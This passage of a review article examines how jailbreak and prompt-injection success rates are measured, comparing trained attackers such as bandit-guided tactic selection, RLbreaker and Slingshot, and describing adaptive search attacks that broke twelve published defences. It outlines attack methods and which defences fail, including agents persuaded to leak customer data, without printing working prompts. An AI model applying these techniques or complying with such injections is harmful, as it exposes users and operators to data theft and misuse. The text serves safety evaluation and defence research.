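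Whether an attack transfers between models also has to be measured separately. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models trained with the same recipe still have different weaknesses. Its judge often misclassified refusals as compliance but seldom made the opposite error, so the study corrects its vulnerability scores for the judge's precision.

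Attacks also need to transfer to new requests. Suppose someone tries 20 templates on 50 requests, and each template has a 10% chance of working on any request. The best template has about a 70% chance of scoring 18% or more by luck. Its score on new requests will fall back to about 10%, so only the score on new requests is worth reporting.

Finally, a success rate is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Many papers give the average number of queries to the first success, but this leaves out the requests that never succeeded. With a limit of 100 tries, the successes against model A take 42 tries on average and those against model B only 10. Model B looks easier to break, although 90% of the requests to it never succeed. *RedDarwin* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the share of goals achieved within *b* queries. Plotting this share for several values of *b* shows how quickly an attack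 works and when further queries stop adding successes.

### What a report has to state

Suppose a developer announces that attacks on its new model succeed 12% of the time. To interpret that number, a reader needs to know:

- what counts as a success, and in particular whether the model only has to try to comply or has to give real help;
- where the requests came from, and how many succeed with no attack under the same number of tries;
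- which attacks were used, what the attacker could see, and whether anyone tuned the attacks on the same target or requests;
- how many tries each request got, and whether the rate is an average over tries or counts any success;
- the target's version, filters, sampling settings and maximum reply length;
- the judge's version, instructions and cutoff, and its error rates on a human-labelled sample, split by target and attack.

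Few papers give all of this. *What Counts as Attack Success?* examined 76 papers and found that 23 had no definition of harm and only five wrote their own. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often described ambiguously how they computed their success rates, and that the published code often left out the computation. Outsiders usually can't fill in the missing details afterwards unless the researchers kept a record of every attempt.

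Publishing a complete record of successful attacks gives attackers a manual. Maple and colleagues withhold their prompts and code from the public but keep the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. This limits who can check the results, but researchers can still publish the budget, the baseline and the judge's error rates.

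## Experiments that set the attackers side by side

Trained attackers usually beat untrained ones in published tests, but it is often unclear how much of the gain comes from training. The trained attacker may also have had more ways to disguise a request, a better model to write its prompts, or thousands more queries.

A fair test of learning compares two versions of an attacker that differ only in how they choose the next attack. One uses a rule it has learned and the other picks at random, but both get the same requests, tactics, helper models, target and judge. Without the random version, a paper can credit learning with gains that came from the tactics or helper models. If plain requests succeed 10% of the time, requests with a random tactic 40%, and requests with a tactic chosen by a trained attacker 60%, then learning added only 20 of the 50 points gained, and adding a tactic at random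 accounts for the other 30.

Both versions also need the same query budget, counting the queries the trained version made during training. The test should use new requests, and researchers should repeat the training several times because results vary between runs. None of the studies below meets all of these conditions.

### Learned choice against random choice

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a side-by-side comparison. It builds on WildTeaming, an earlier method that uses lists of 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics from the internet. WildTeaming picks a request and some tactics at random and tells an attacker model to combine them into a prompt. With two tactics per prompt, there are more than 8 trillion possible instructions, so even a long run can try only a tiny fraction of them.

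Zymet and colleagues kept the lists and the attacker model but replaced the random pick with a contextual bandit. The bandit in Red-Bandit learns a separate success rate for each of ten styles. A contextual bandit predicts success from a description of each option, so it can also rate combinations that it has never tried. Each trial goes as follows:

1. Draw 500 combinations of a request and a tactic at random.
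2. Have a small neural network, with about 2,200 weights, predict the reward for each combination from its embeddings, and estimate how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Draw a random score for each combination from a bell curve with that average and spread, and pick the combination with the highest score.
4. Have the attacker write the prompt, send it to the target, and update the network with the judge's verdict.

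The third step, known as Thompson sampling, makes the bandit explore. If one combination has a predicted reward of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another has 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the second will get the higher score about one time in six. A single setting scales the uncertainty, and it was high for the "exploratory" bandit and low for the "aggressive" one. Neither could reuse a combination that had already succeeded.

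Each method had 10,000 trials per target:

| Target | Choice of attack | Success rate | Different requests broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Random | 25.2% | 2,408 |
| | Exploratory bandit | 36.3% | 3,021 |
| | Aggressive bandit | 56.7% | 2,613 |
| Llama 3 70B | Random | 8.8% | 864 |
| | Exploratory bandit | 15.5% | 1,321 |
| | Aggressive bandit | 45.0% | 1,052 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Random | 18.3% | 1,763 |
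| | Exploratory bandit | 24.7% | 2,240 |
| | Aggressive bandit | 55.8% | 1,900 |

The aggressive bandit more than doubled the success rate on every target and increased it fivefold on Llama 3 70B. The 10,000 trials include the ones used for learning, even the early ones, when the network had learned almost nothing. The bandit took about as long to run as random choice.

The gain is much smaller in the last column. On Llama 3 70B, the aggressive bandit had five times as many successes as random choice but broke only 22% more requests. On the other two targets, it broke about 8% more. The bandit had found requests that the target would answer and kept returning to them with new tactics. The exploratory bandit succeeded less often than the aggressive one but broke 25% to 53% more requests than random choice. Using three tactics per prompt reduced this trade-off, and the aggressive bandit then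 broke 53% more requests than random choice on Mistral and 59% more on Llama 3.3.

The bandit chose the requests as well as the tactics, so part of its gain came from choosing requests that the target was more likely to answer. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the two success rates have different goal distributions. Choosing easier requests is fine for a developer looking for weak spots, but the comparison doesn't show that a learned choice of tactic is better at getting a target to answer a given request. Zymet and colleagues suspect that their targets are guarded against particular kinds of request more than against particular kinds of tactic.

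Another concern is that the same safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, was used to reward the bandit and to count its successes. The bandit may therefore have learned to find replies that the classifier gets wrong, which random choice can't learn to do. But what the bandit learned did carry over to other targets. An aggressive bandit trained on Mistral succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama 3 70B without further training, almost three times the rate of random choice.

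Chen, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested learned choice earlier, in *When LLM Meets DRL*, with an attacker called RLbreaker. It starts with a jailbreak template and has up to five steps to improve it. At each step, a small trained network chooses how a helper model will rewrite the template: rephrase it, shorten it, expand it, cross it with another, or write a similar one. During training, the reward is the similarity between the target's reply and a reference answer from a model without safety training.

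Chen and colleagues mainly compared RLbreaker with GPTFuzzer, a genetic search that uses the same kinds of rewriting but picks among them at random. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLbreaker succeeded on 53% of new questions to the largest Llama 2 model, and GPTFuzzer on 15%. On Vicuna 13B the rates were closer, at 91% and 81%. GPT-3.5 rewrote RLbreaker's templates, while a small Llama 2 model rewrote GPTFuzzer's. This difference may not matter much, since RLbreaker did nearly as well with the small Llama 2 model.

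The RLbreaker paper also includes the right kind of control, a version that chose its rewrites at random. Success dropped noticeably on both targets tested, and it also dropped when an untrained language model made the choices. But the random version skipped the training phase, which produces a pool of rewritten templates as well as a trained network. RLbreaker starts its test attacks from that pool, and it isn't clear whether the random version had the same one. If it didn't, some of the drop came from starting with worse templates. A cleaner control would also have chosen at random during training, then started its test attacks from the resulting pool.

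Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument against random search. Take a grid of *n* × *n* squares with a prize hidden in one of them. A search that goes through the squares in order needs at most *n*² visits. A search that picks squares at random misses with probability 1 − 1/*n*² each time, so for a 95% chance of finding the prize it needs *m* visits, where

(1 − 1/*n*²)^*m* = 0.05, which gives *m* ≈ 3*n*²

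On a grid of 10 by 10, that is about 300 visits instead of 100. But the random search does worse only because it revisits squares. If it kept a list of the squares it had visited, it would also need at most *n*² visits without learning anything about where the prize was, so the argument supports keeping records rather than training an attacker.

### Trained attackers against their untrained selves

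Another way to isolate the effect of learning is to compare a trained attacker with a copy from before its training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, does this with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it with GRPO to pursue any goal described in plain language, such as getting the target to write malware. For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for the judge. The untrained copy got the same detailed prompts, which makes it a stronger baseline than most.

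The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 85% on the goals used in training, but only from 20.9% to 29.4% on new goals, so the attacker seems to have learned a lot about its training goals and much less about attacking in general. Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the training data, but success on some new goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting after the first pass.

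However, a language model graded the replies on familiar goals, using the same kind of rubric as in training, while garak's detectors graded those on new goals, mostly with fixed rules. Some of the 85% may therefore reflect skill at satisfying rubrics. On a few new goals neither version succeeded, because the model that wrote the prompts had changed the goal so much that the detector was checking for something else. These zeros lower both averages and shrink the gap between them.

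Another version of the attacker, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the new goals. But Padmakumar and colleagues had already picked the version that scored 29.4% as the best overall, based on its results on familiar goals. A developer who has to choose an attacker before seeing the new goals should expect a result closer to 29.4%.

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, report a much larger gain. Their target is an agent that uses tools to manage things like email, bank accounts and travel bookings. The attacker, Slingshot, has no tools of its own, so it has to persuade the agent to do something the agent would normally refuse, such as revealing a customer's passport number. Software checks whether the agent did it.

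On 41 test tasks, Slingshot succeeded in 67.0% of its attempts and its untrained copy in 1.7%. Nellessen and Kachman chose these tasks because the untrained copy succeeded on them at most 6% of the time. This is a sensible way to find tasks the agent strongly resists, but it guarantees that the untrained copy's success rate will be near zero, so the forty-fold gain can't be expected on tasks in general. They also made their full set of 575 tasks by varying the names, documents and wording in a smaller set, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks.

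Slingshot's success was uneven across tasks. If every attempt on every task had a 67% chance of success, ten attempts would almost never all fail. Averaged over the tasks, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts was 80.4%, so it must have hardly ever succeeded on a substantial minority of them.

Slingshot learned to send short commands, about 70 tokens long, that read more like a developer's instructions than like conversation. Nellessen and Kachman had expected it to learn elaborate manipulation. In training, an attacker that could send only one message reached a peak success rate of 73%, compared with 77% for one that could send three.

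Slingshot then attacked other targets without being retrained, using the same 41 tasks with 100 attempts each. One version of the untrained copy was given only the goal, and the other also got advice on strategy and stealth.

| Target | Untrained, goal only | Untrained, with advice | Slingshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B (used in training) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
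| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Nellessen and Kachman treat the baseline with advice as the stronger one, which is true for the model they trained on. On Gemini and DeepSeek, though, the advice made the attacker worse. Training gained 28 points on Gemini over the baseline with advice, but only 15 over the better baseline without it.

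On the last three targets, Slingshot, the trained attacker, did worse than the untrained copy with advice. GPT-5 Nano refused 99% of Slingshot's attempts but only 62% of the untrained copy's. Slingshot failed in all 4,100 attempts against Claude 3 Haiku, while the untrained copy succeeded about once in every 80. Slingshot had learned one way of attacking, and these models happened to resist it. A near-zero success rate from one attacker can therefore be misleading, even if that attacker was trained and did well against other targets.

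### Which parts of the training help

Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, changed one component of RLbreaker at a time. They attacked four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each version of the attacker five times, which few other studies do.

They first compared an all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

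| Target | Plain requests | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14% | 32% (27–38) | 37% (35–38) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 31% (29–34) | 35% (34–37) |
| Qwen3 4B | 16% | 63% (57–69) | 46% (45–48) |
| Tiny Aya 3B | 39% | 59% (55–64) | 49% (47–51) |

The graded reward did slightly better on the Llama models, though this advantage is uncertain because the ranges overlap. It did clearly worse on the other two. With safety filters before and after each target, the graded reward did better with every combination of target and filter, as one would expect when successes are rare. Slingshot also benefited from partial credit. Its success rate fell from 67.0% to 58.5% without it, although that version had also trained on single messages instead of conversations.

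The two rewards also differ in how they combine results when the attacker tries a template on several questions at once. According to the formula in the paper's appendix, the graded reward depends only on the best reply in the batch, so one good reply can score as high as many. The all-or-nothing reward is the share of the batch that succeeded, which is almost exactly what the final test measures. Either this difference or the grading could explain why the all-or-nothing reward did better on Qwen and Tiny Aya.

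The trained attacker became less successful across the targets when Mohammedalamen and colleagues gave it five more ways to rewrite a template, such as adding a professional persona or a translation step. All five were based on techniques that earlier work had found effective. A second learning algorithm showed a similar trend. The researchers argue that an attacker with ten actions and the same training budget has a harder time learning which ones are useful. That is plausible, but the new actions may simply have been less effective than the old ones. Testing an attacker that chose at random from five actions and then from ten would have settled this, but the study didn't include that control. It compares the trained attacker only with plain requests, so some of the rise in success from 16% to 63% on Qwen probably comes from the templates rather than from learning.

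Allowing up to 50 rewrites per attack instead of five raised the success rate on the Llama models, lowered it on Qwen and made little difference on Tiny Aya. The paper nevertheless gives graded rewards and longer attacks as the main reasons attacks succeed. Its results support this for the Llama models but not in general.

The measure of success is also weak. A reply counts if its embedding has a similarity of at least 0.7 to a reference answer and it contains no stock refusal phrase. Mohammedalamen and colleagues acknowledge that some reference answers may be refusals, which would inflate the success rate. In their one worked example of a jailbreak, the target first refused a question about teaching children to get and use firearms. After 18 rewrites, it produced a long guide that told parents to check local laws, store guns safely and find a qualified instructor. The guide scored 0.93,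 although many people would consider it harmless.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on frontier models

Most of the targets so far have been small or old models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested much stronger ones but did not use a trained attacker. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran the study with the 7,826 requests and the HackAgent toolkit described earlier. The institute attacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 first and Fable 5.1 some months later.

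The four kinds of attack differ in how much they adapt. Static obfuscation applies one of six fixed transformations, such as an encoding, a split-up request or a role-play wrapper. In one-shot persuasion, an attacker model rewrites each request to make it more convincing, without feedback from the target. PAIR and Tree of Attacks with Pruning revise their prompts based on the target's replies. An attack counts as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classify the reply as harmful.

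| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (some categories only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A developer who tested Opus 4.8 with obfuscation alone would have seen one success in almost 600 attempts, while tree search succeeded on about one request in 12.

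These rates are based on different numbers of prompts per attempt, since each obfuscated prompt counts as a separate attempt while a whole tree search counts as one. With the study's settings, the standard tree search algorithm can send up to 24 prompts per request, while obfuscation sent six. Obfuscation had 80 successes on Opus 4.8. Even if every success was on a different request, it broke only 1.0% of the requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search. The extra prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

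Persuasion and obfuscation are easier to compare, because both send a single prompt and get no feedback. Persuasion succeeded about 18 times as often as obfuscation on Opus 4.8 and 12 times as often on Fable 5. Much of the advantage over fixed templates therefore comes from having a model write a new disguise for each request, even without feedback. The tree search results support this, since about half of its recorded successes on both Fable models came at the first step, when it had little or no feedback to use.

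The results suggest that Fable 5.1 is much easier to persuade than Fable 5, but a newer Qwen model wrote the prompts in the second round, and the institute never reran Fable 5 with it. The study argues that a stronger attacker should have raised success about equally for every kind of attack, whereas persuasion rose much more than tree search. This argument isn't convincing, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on the first prompt, while tree search can recover from a bad one, so a better writer should help persuasion more. The study concedes that only the direction of the change is defensible, not its size.

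Fable 5 also returned text in only 56% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1, which removes most of Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8. The study concludes that this lead came mainly from declining to reply. An empty reply does no harm, so the success rate across all attempts is the better guide to how much harmful text the model produces. The rate among answered attempts better indicates what might happen if Anthropic made the model answer more often.

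The ranking also depends partly on the judges. With persuasion and tree search combined, the success rate was 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1 when four of the five judges had to confirm a success. When one vote was enough, the order reversed, with rates of 10.4% and 9.9%. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule. An earlier version of the study used three judges, one of which confirmed at least 99% of the attempts it saw, so its vote carried almost no information. The scorer that guided the attacks was even less reliable as a final judge. The five-judge panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes this scorer had recorded for PAIR on Opus 4.8. The panel never saw attempts that the scorer had marked as failures, so the published rates are probably too low.

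### Weak baselines and the cost of training

A new attacker can look good because its rivals were tested poorly. When Chen and colleagues compared RLbreaker with PAIR, they limited PAIR to three conversations of five rounds, or at most 15 prompts per question, while its inventors had allowed up to 90. PAIR succeeded on 0.9% of questions to the largest Llama 2 model. RLbreaker's own budget is hard to work out. The paper caps each method at 10,000 queries, including RLbreaker's training. If that cap covers the whole test of about 310 questions, each question gets about 32 queries, yet the settings allow up to 1,000 starting templates per question on some targets.

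Zymet and colleagues also tested their bandit on HarmBench, this time with each request fixed so that the bandit chose only the tactic. It succeeded on 100% of requests to Mistral 7B and 93.4% to Llama 3 70B. The best earlier method in their comparison, AutoDAN-Turbo, scored 97.6% on Mistral and 67.2% on Llama, but they copied those figures from the AutoDAN-Turbo paper instead of running the method themselves. Their bandit had up to 150 attempts per request, not counting 10,000 training trials.

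This was also the test where a random version would have been most useful, but it didn't include one. In the main experiment, random choice succeeded 8.8% of the time on Llama 3 70B. If every request had that chance on each attempt, 150 random attempts would succeed on practically all of them, since 1 − 0.912^150 is more than 99.99%. Some requests are much harder than others, so the true figure would be lower, but random choice might still have come close to the bandit's 93.4%.

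Training costs can be far larger than test budgets. Slingshot trained for 460 steps with 256 attacks in each, or 117,760 attacks, and used about 156 hours of graphics-processor time. The test used 100 attempts per task. If training takes *T* attempts and reduces the average number needed for a success from *q*₀ to *q*, it pays for itself after

*T* / (*q*₀ − *q*) tasks

The untrained attacker needed an average of 52.3 attempts on the tasks it solved, and Slingshot needed 1.3 on those it solved. Training would therefore reduce the total number of attempts only after roughly 2,300 tasks of this kind, and the test had 41. With the same total budget, the untrained attacker could have made almost 2,900 more attempts at each task. When the researchers were selecting the tasks, it had succeeded at each one at least once in 100 attempts, so it would very probably have solved all or nearly all of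 them again.

The comparison between the NVIDIA attacker and its untrained copy has a similar imbalance. Three passes through the 36,220 training prompts would produce more than 108,000 attacks at one per prompt, and GRPO samples several per prompt. The untrained copy got no extra attempts to make up for this.

Still, a training query isn't always as risky for an attacker as a query to the real target. Nellessen and Kachman point out that someone can train on an open model and then attack a commercial one, whose provider never sees the training. Slingshot, trained only against a Qwen model, succeeded in 56% of its attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash. A provider monitoring for suspicious use would see only those attempts. A fair comparison should therefore report both the total number of queries and the number sent to the target.

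## Published defences attacked again by stronger methods

The team that builds a defence usually also measures how often attacks succeed against it. If someone else then attacks the same defence with a stronger method, the difference between the two success rates shows how much the first depended on a weak attacker. Researchers tested defences for image classifiers this way for years before they did the same for language models.

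### The precedent in image classification

A program that labels a photo correctly may mislabel it after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Attackers usually find such a change by following the program's gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven worked by disrupting the gradient, for instance by passing the image through a step with no usable slope. This made the standard attack fail, but the harmful changes still existed. Athalye and colleagues estimated the missing gradients in other ways and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

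On one common set of images, with the same limit on pixel changes, classifiers using four of the broken defences were right 0% to 9% of the time. A classifier trained on fresh attacks against itself was still right 47% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues also suggested ways to check that an attack works properly. For example, an attacker who can change the image without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is flawed.

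By 2020 nearly all new defences came with a test against an attack designed for them, up from a third in 2018. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they selected for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Often the original team had tested its defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defence. Twelve of the thirteen teams agreed that the new attacks worked, and the other didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

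### Twelve defences for language models

Tramèr and Carlini were also among the researchers behind *The Attacker Moves Second*, the 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences for language models. The defences were of four kinds:

- Prompting: Spotlighting marks off trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimised to prevent harmful replies.
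- Training: Circuit Breakers trains a model against jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train it to ignore instructions in outside data.
- Filtering: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate models that look for attacks.
- Secret knowledge: Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that an injection is likely to disturb.

The researchers had four families of attack, based on gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers. For each defence, they chose the ones they thought most likely to work. They tested eight defences with search and human attackers, and the other four with a trained attacker. They also used GCG against RPO.

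In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote eight new candidates per round, and a critic model graded the results from 1 to 10. Each search could send the target up to 800 queries. The trained attacker made five attempts per session, with the outcome of each attempt available to it, and was trained with GRPO over many sessions. It was also given the methods section of the paper that described the defence. This automated part of what Tramèr and colleagues had thought only people could do, although the researchers still wrote a separate scoring rule for each defence. The researchers also checked every success by hand, because automatic judges can be wrong.

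They ran the search attack on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public test in which an agent uses tools such as email and workplace chat. Each scenario combines a user's task with an injected one, and a script checks whether the agent carried out the injected task. The fixed attack in the table is a single template that comes with AgentDojo. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

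| Target model | Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| | MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 57% |
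| | Meta-SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| | PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |

The trained attacker did at least as well on the other defences. It succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO (GCG reached 96%), on 100% against Circuit Breakers, and on every case tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it got the target to do the wrong task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would.

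In the study's summary, fixed attacks succeed as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting defences for agents, while search succeeds more than 95% of the time. The contrast in the table is less dramatic, because the 1% comes from applying Spotlighting to a model that already had Meta-SecAlign's training. On ordinary Gemini, Spotlighting hardly reduced even the fixed attack's success rate.

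GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example of how little a fixed attack can reveal. The template never worked on it, even with no defence, so the template's success rate would also have been 0% with any defence added. Search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

Other researchers had already broken some of these defences. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes an earlier attack on Circuit Breakers that also reached a 100% success rate, after only three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), attacks in a study from early 2025 broke eight defences against indirect prompt injection more than half the time.

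### Why defences fit the attacks they were built on

A model trained to refuse a known template may learn only to recognise its wording. Similarly, a model trained to ignore injected instructions may learn to detect their wording, tone or position rather than who wrote them, because that is easier to learn. Tests built from similar examples won't reveal the problem. An attacker can keep the same goal and change whichever feature the model relies on. An adaptive search does this without knowing the feature, because it builds on the variants that get through.

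Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found this kind of shortcut in their own earlier method, SecAlign. It had always placed the training injections at the end of the outside text, and the model learned to ignore the last instruction, even when that was the user's request. A Llama model trained this way completed only 15.5% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. Moving about half the injections to the beginning raised this to 84.5%. Fixed attacks succeeded 0% of the time on the first version and 1.9% on the second, so the model with the shortcut would have scored better on a test of security alone.

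Meta-SecAlign's training examples are still narrow. In 90% of them, someone else's instruction simply appears before or after the data, and the other 10% imitate a finished exchange followed by a new instruction.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, argue that all four kinds of defence are flawed because they check whether the outside text looks or behaves like an attack, and the attacker controls that text. They would rather have the agent check whether its next action serves the user's request, which stays the same however the attacker rewords the injection. They also warn that training on adaptive attacks can leave gaps if the attacker keeps repeating one successful trick.

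### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that an agent would encounter, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and revised the text. In 29 scenarios, people and the search program faced the same tasks, defences and models. People succeeded in all 29, and the program succeeded in 69%.

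The 100% is a collective rate, which counts a scenario as broken if anyone broke it. If 200 people attempt a scenario and each independently has a 2% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one will succeed, although a typical participant will almost certainly fail. Successes were even rarer in some of the contest's challenges. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini behind Prompt Sandwiching.

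A collective rate is the right measure for a developer who wants to know whether a vulnerability exists, but it doesn't show that a person is a better attacker than the program. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse. The program also had only one run per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. If each run had a 69% chance of breaking any given scenario, three runs per scenario would have broken 97% of them. The real figure would probably be lower, since some scenarios are harder than others.

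Still, the program failed in nine scenarios that people managed to break. A developer who relied on it alone would have wrongly concluded that all nine were secure, even though it was a far stronger attack than the tests in most defence papers. Since then, GPT-Red has beaten human red-teamers in at least one contest.

### What the rates can support

Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates aren't comparable across defences. The 100% rate against Circuit Breakers comes from a trained attacker making harmful requests, and the 71% rate against PIGuard comes from a search that tried to misdirect an agent, so the difference doesn't show that PIGuard is the better defence.

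Choosing the most promising attack for each defence also pushes the rates up. This is fair for testing whether a defence is robust, because one attack that works reliably is enough to refute that claim. Showing that a defence is useless, however, requires running the same attack on an undefended model. The AgentDojo results allow this comparison, and they are less one-sided than the headline result. Meta-SecAlign reduced the search attack's success only from 100% to 96%, but the typical successful search took 37 queries instead of 14. PIGuard gave Gemini some real protection, but the agent then completed about half as many ordinary tasks.

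Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the results for Gemini and Llama but not those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 47% without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. Each scenario was run only once, so part of that drop may be due to chance.

They also left out one family of defences. In a "plan-then-execute" system such as CaMeL, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any outside text, so an injection can't add a new one. Most of the selected attacks would have been certain to fail against such a system. The researchers point out that these systems suit only some tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do. Because of this omission, the study's result applies only to defences that depend on a model resisting or recognising an attack.

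### How powerful an attacker to assume

The most common objection is that real attackers have less time, money and information than these researchers did. The search program could query the target 800 times and received each detector's confidence score for an attack. A criminal who hides an instruction in a web page may never learn what an agent did with it. The company running the agent might also block the attacker's account after a hundred suspicious attempts.

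Nasr and colleagues reply that they are testing whether a defence works, not the resources needed to break it. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

Their data are a better reply to the computing-power part of the objection than the principle is. The median successful search took 14 queries against Spotlighting on Gemini, and no combination of model and defence had a median above 110. These medians exclude failed searches, but most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

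Later work also found that the attacks take little time and few queries. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt injection, tested seven defences with an attack that revises its text after each failure. On six of them it needed fewer than two rounds on average, and an attack took about eight seconds. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacker against a small version of Meta-SecAlign and then tested it on 1,700 cases. Training and testing together took 32,000 queries, or about 19 per case, compared with 44 for PAIR and 48 for tree search.

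The objection about the attacker's information is stronger. Against MELON on a Llama model, search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% when it had full details. Knowing the details helped the attacker, but the defence usually failed even without that knowledge.

Being able to query the target seems to matter more. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran GCG and tree search on AgentDojo with compute budgets they considered reasonable. On a small open Qwen model, tree search succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%. On GPT-5, tree search succeeded about 5% of the time. Attacks built on the small models didn't transfer to GPT-5, so they would have failed for an attacker who could not query GPT-5 itself.

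The strong attacker is therefore more realistic for some products than for others. Anyone can buy access to a public assistant, practise on it in private and then plant the finished attack where other customers' assistants will read it. An outsider can't practise on a company's internal agent in the same way, so an attack success rate measured with hundreds of queries and full feedback probably overstates the immediate risk to that agent, unless the agent runs on a model the attacker can query elsewhere.

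### Replies from defence researchers and new tests

Defence researchers have mostly accepted the criticism. Chawin Sitawarin, one of the main contributors to Nasr and colleagues' study, had helped to create StruQ, one of the defences the study broke. Two other members of the StruQ team, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, later worked on Meta-SecAlign and then on *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026), which attacked Meta-SecAlign again and proposed a replacement.

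Several defences were applied to the same Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The fixed attacks used six standard formats. The basic adaptive attack adjusted one of these formats to match how Qwen marks the parts of a conversation. The strongest attack was PISmith's method, which trains a new attacker on each defended model and gives it ten tries per case.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Basic adaptive attack | Trained attacker |
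|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 5.5% | 94.0% |
| GRPO training | 15.0% | 2.3% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 0.2% | 9.0% |

The basic adaptive attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 5.5% of the time, while the trained attacker succeeded 94% of the time. Someone who ran only the basic attack could truthfully have called the test adaptive. As with image classifiers in 2020, adapting a weak attack to the target isn't enough to test a defence properly.

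SecOPD trains the model by judging its reply word by word. The older methods judge the whole reply, which works poorly when the reply does both what the user asked and what the attacker asked. In SecOPD, the defended model answers a text that contains an injection, and a copy of the original model reads the same text without it. The copy then estimates how likely each word of the answer is. Words that make sense only as a response to the injection are rated unlikely, and the defended model learns to avoid them.

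SecOPD's training injections were about as simple as Meta-SecAlign's, so a narrow set of examples can't be the only reason Meta-SecAlign failed. How a model learns from its examples evidently matters too. However, the team that built SecOPD measured the 9.0% itself, using one kind of attacker, and similar evidence once supported many of the defences that were later broken. Peng and colleagues say that future attacks may break SecOPD and that they don't claim to have solved prompt injection.

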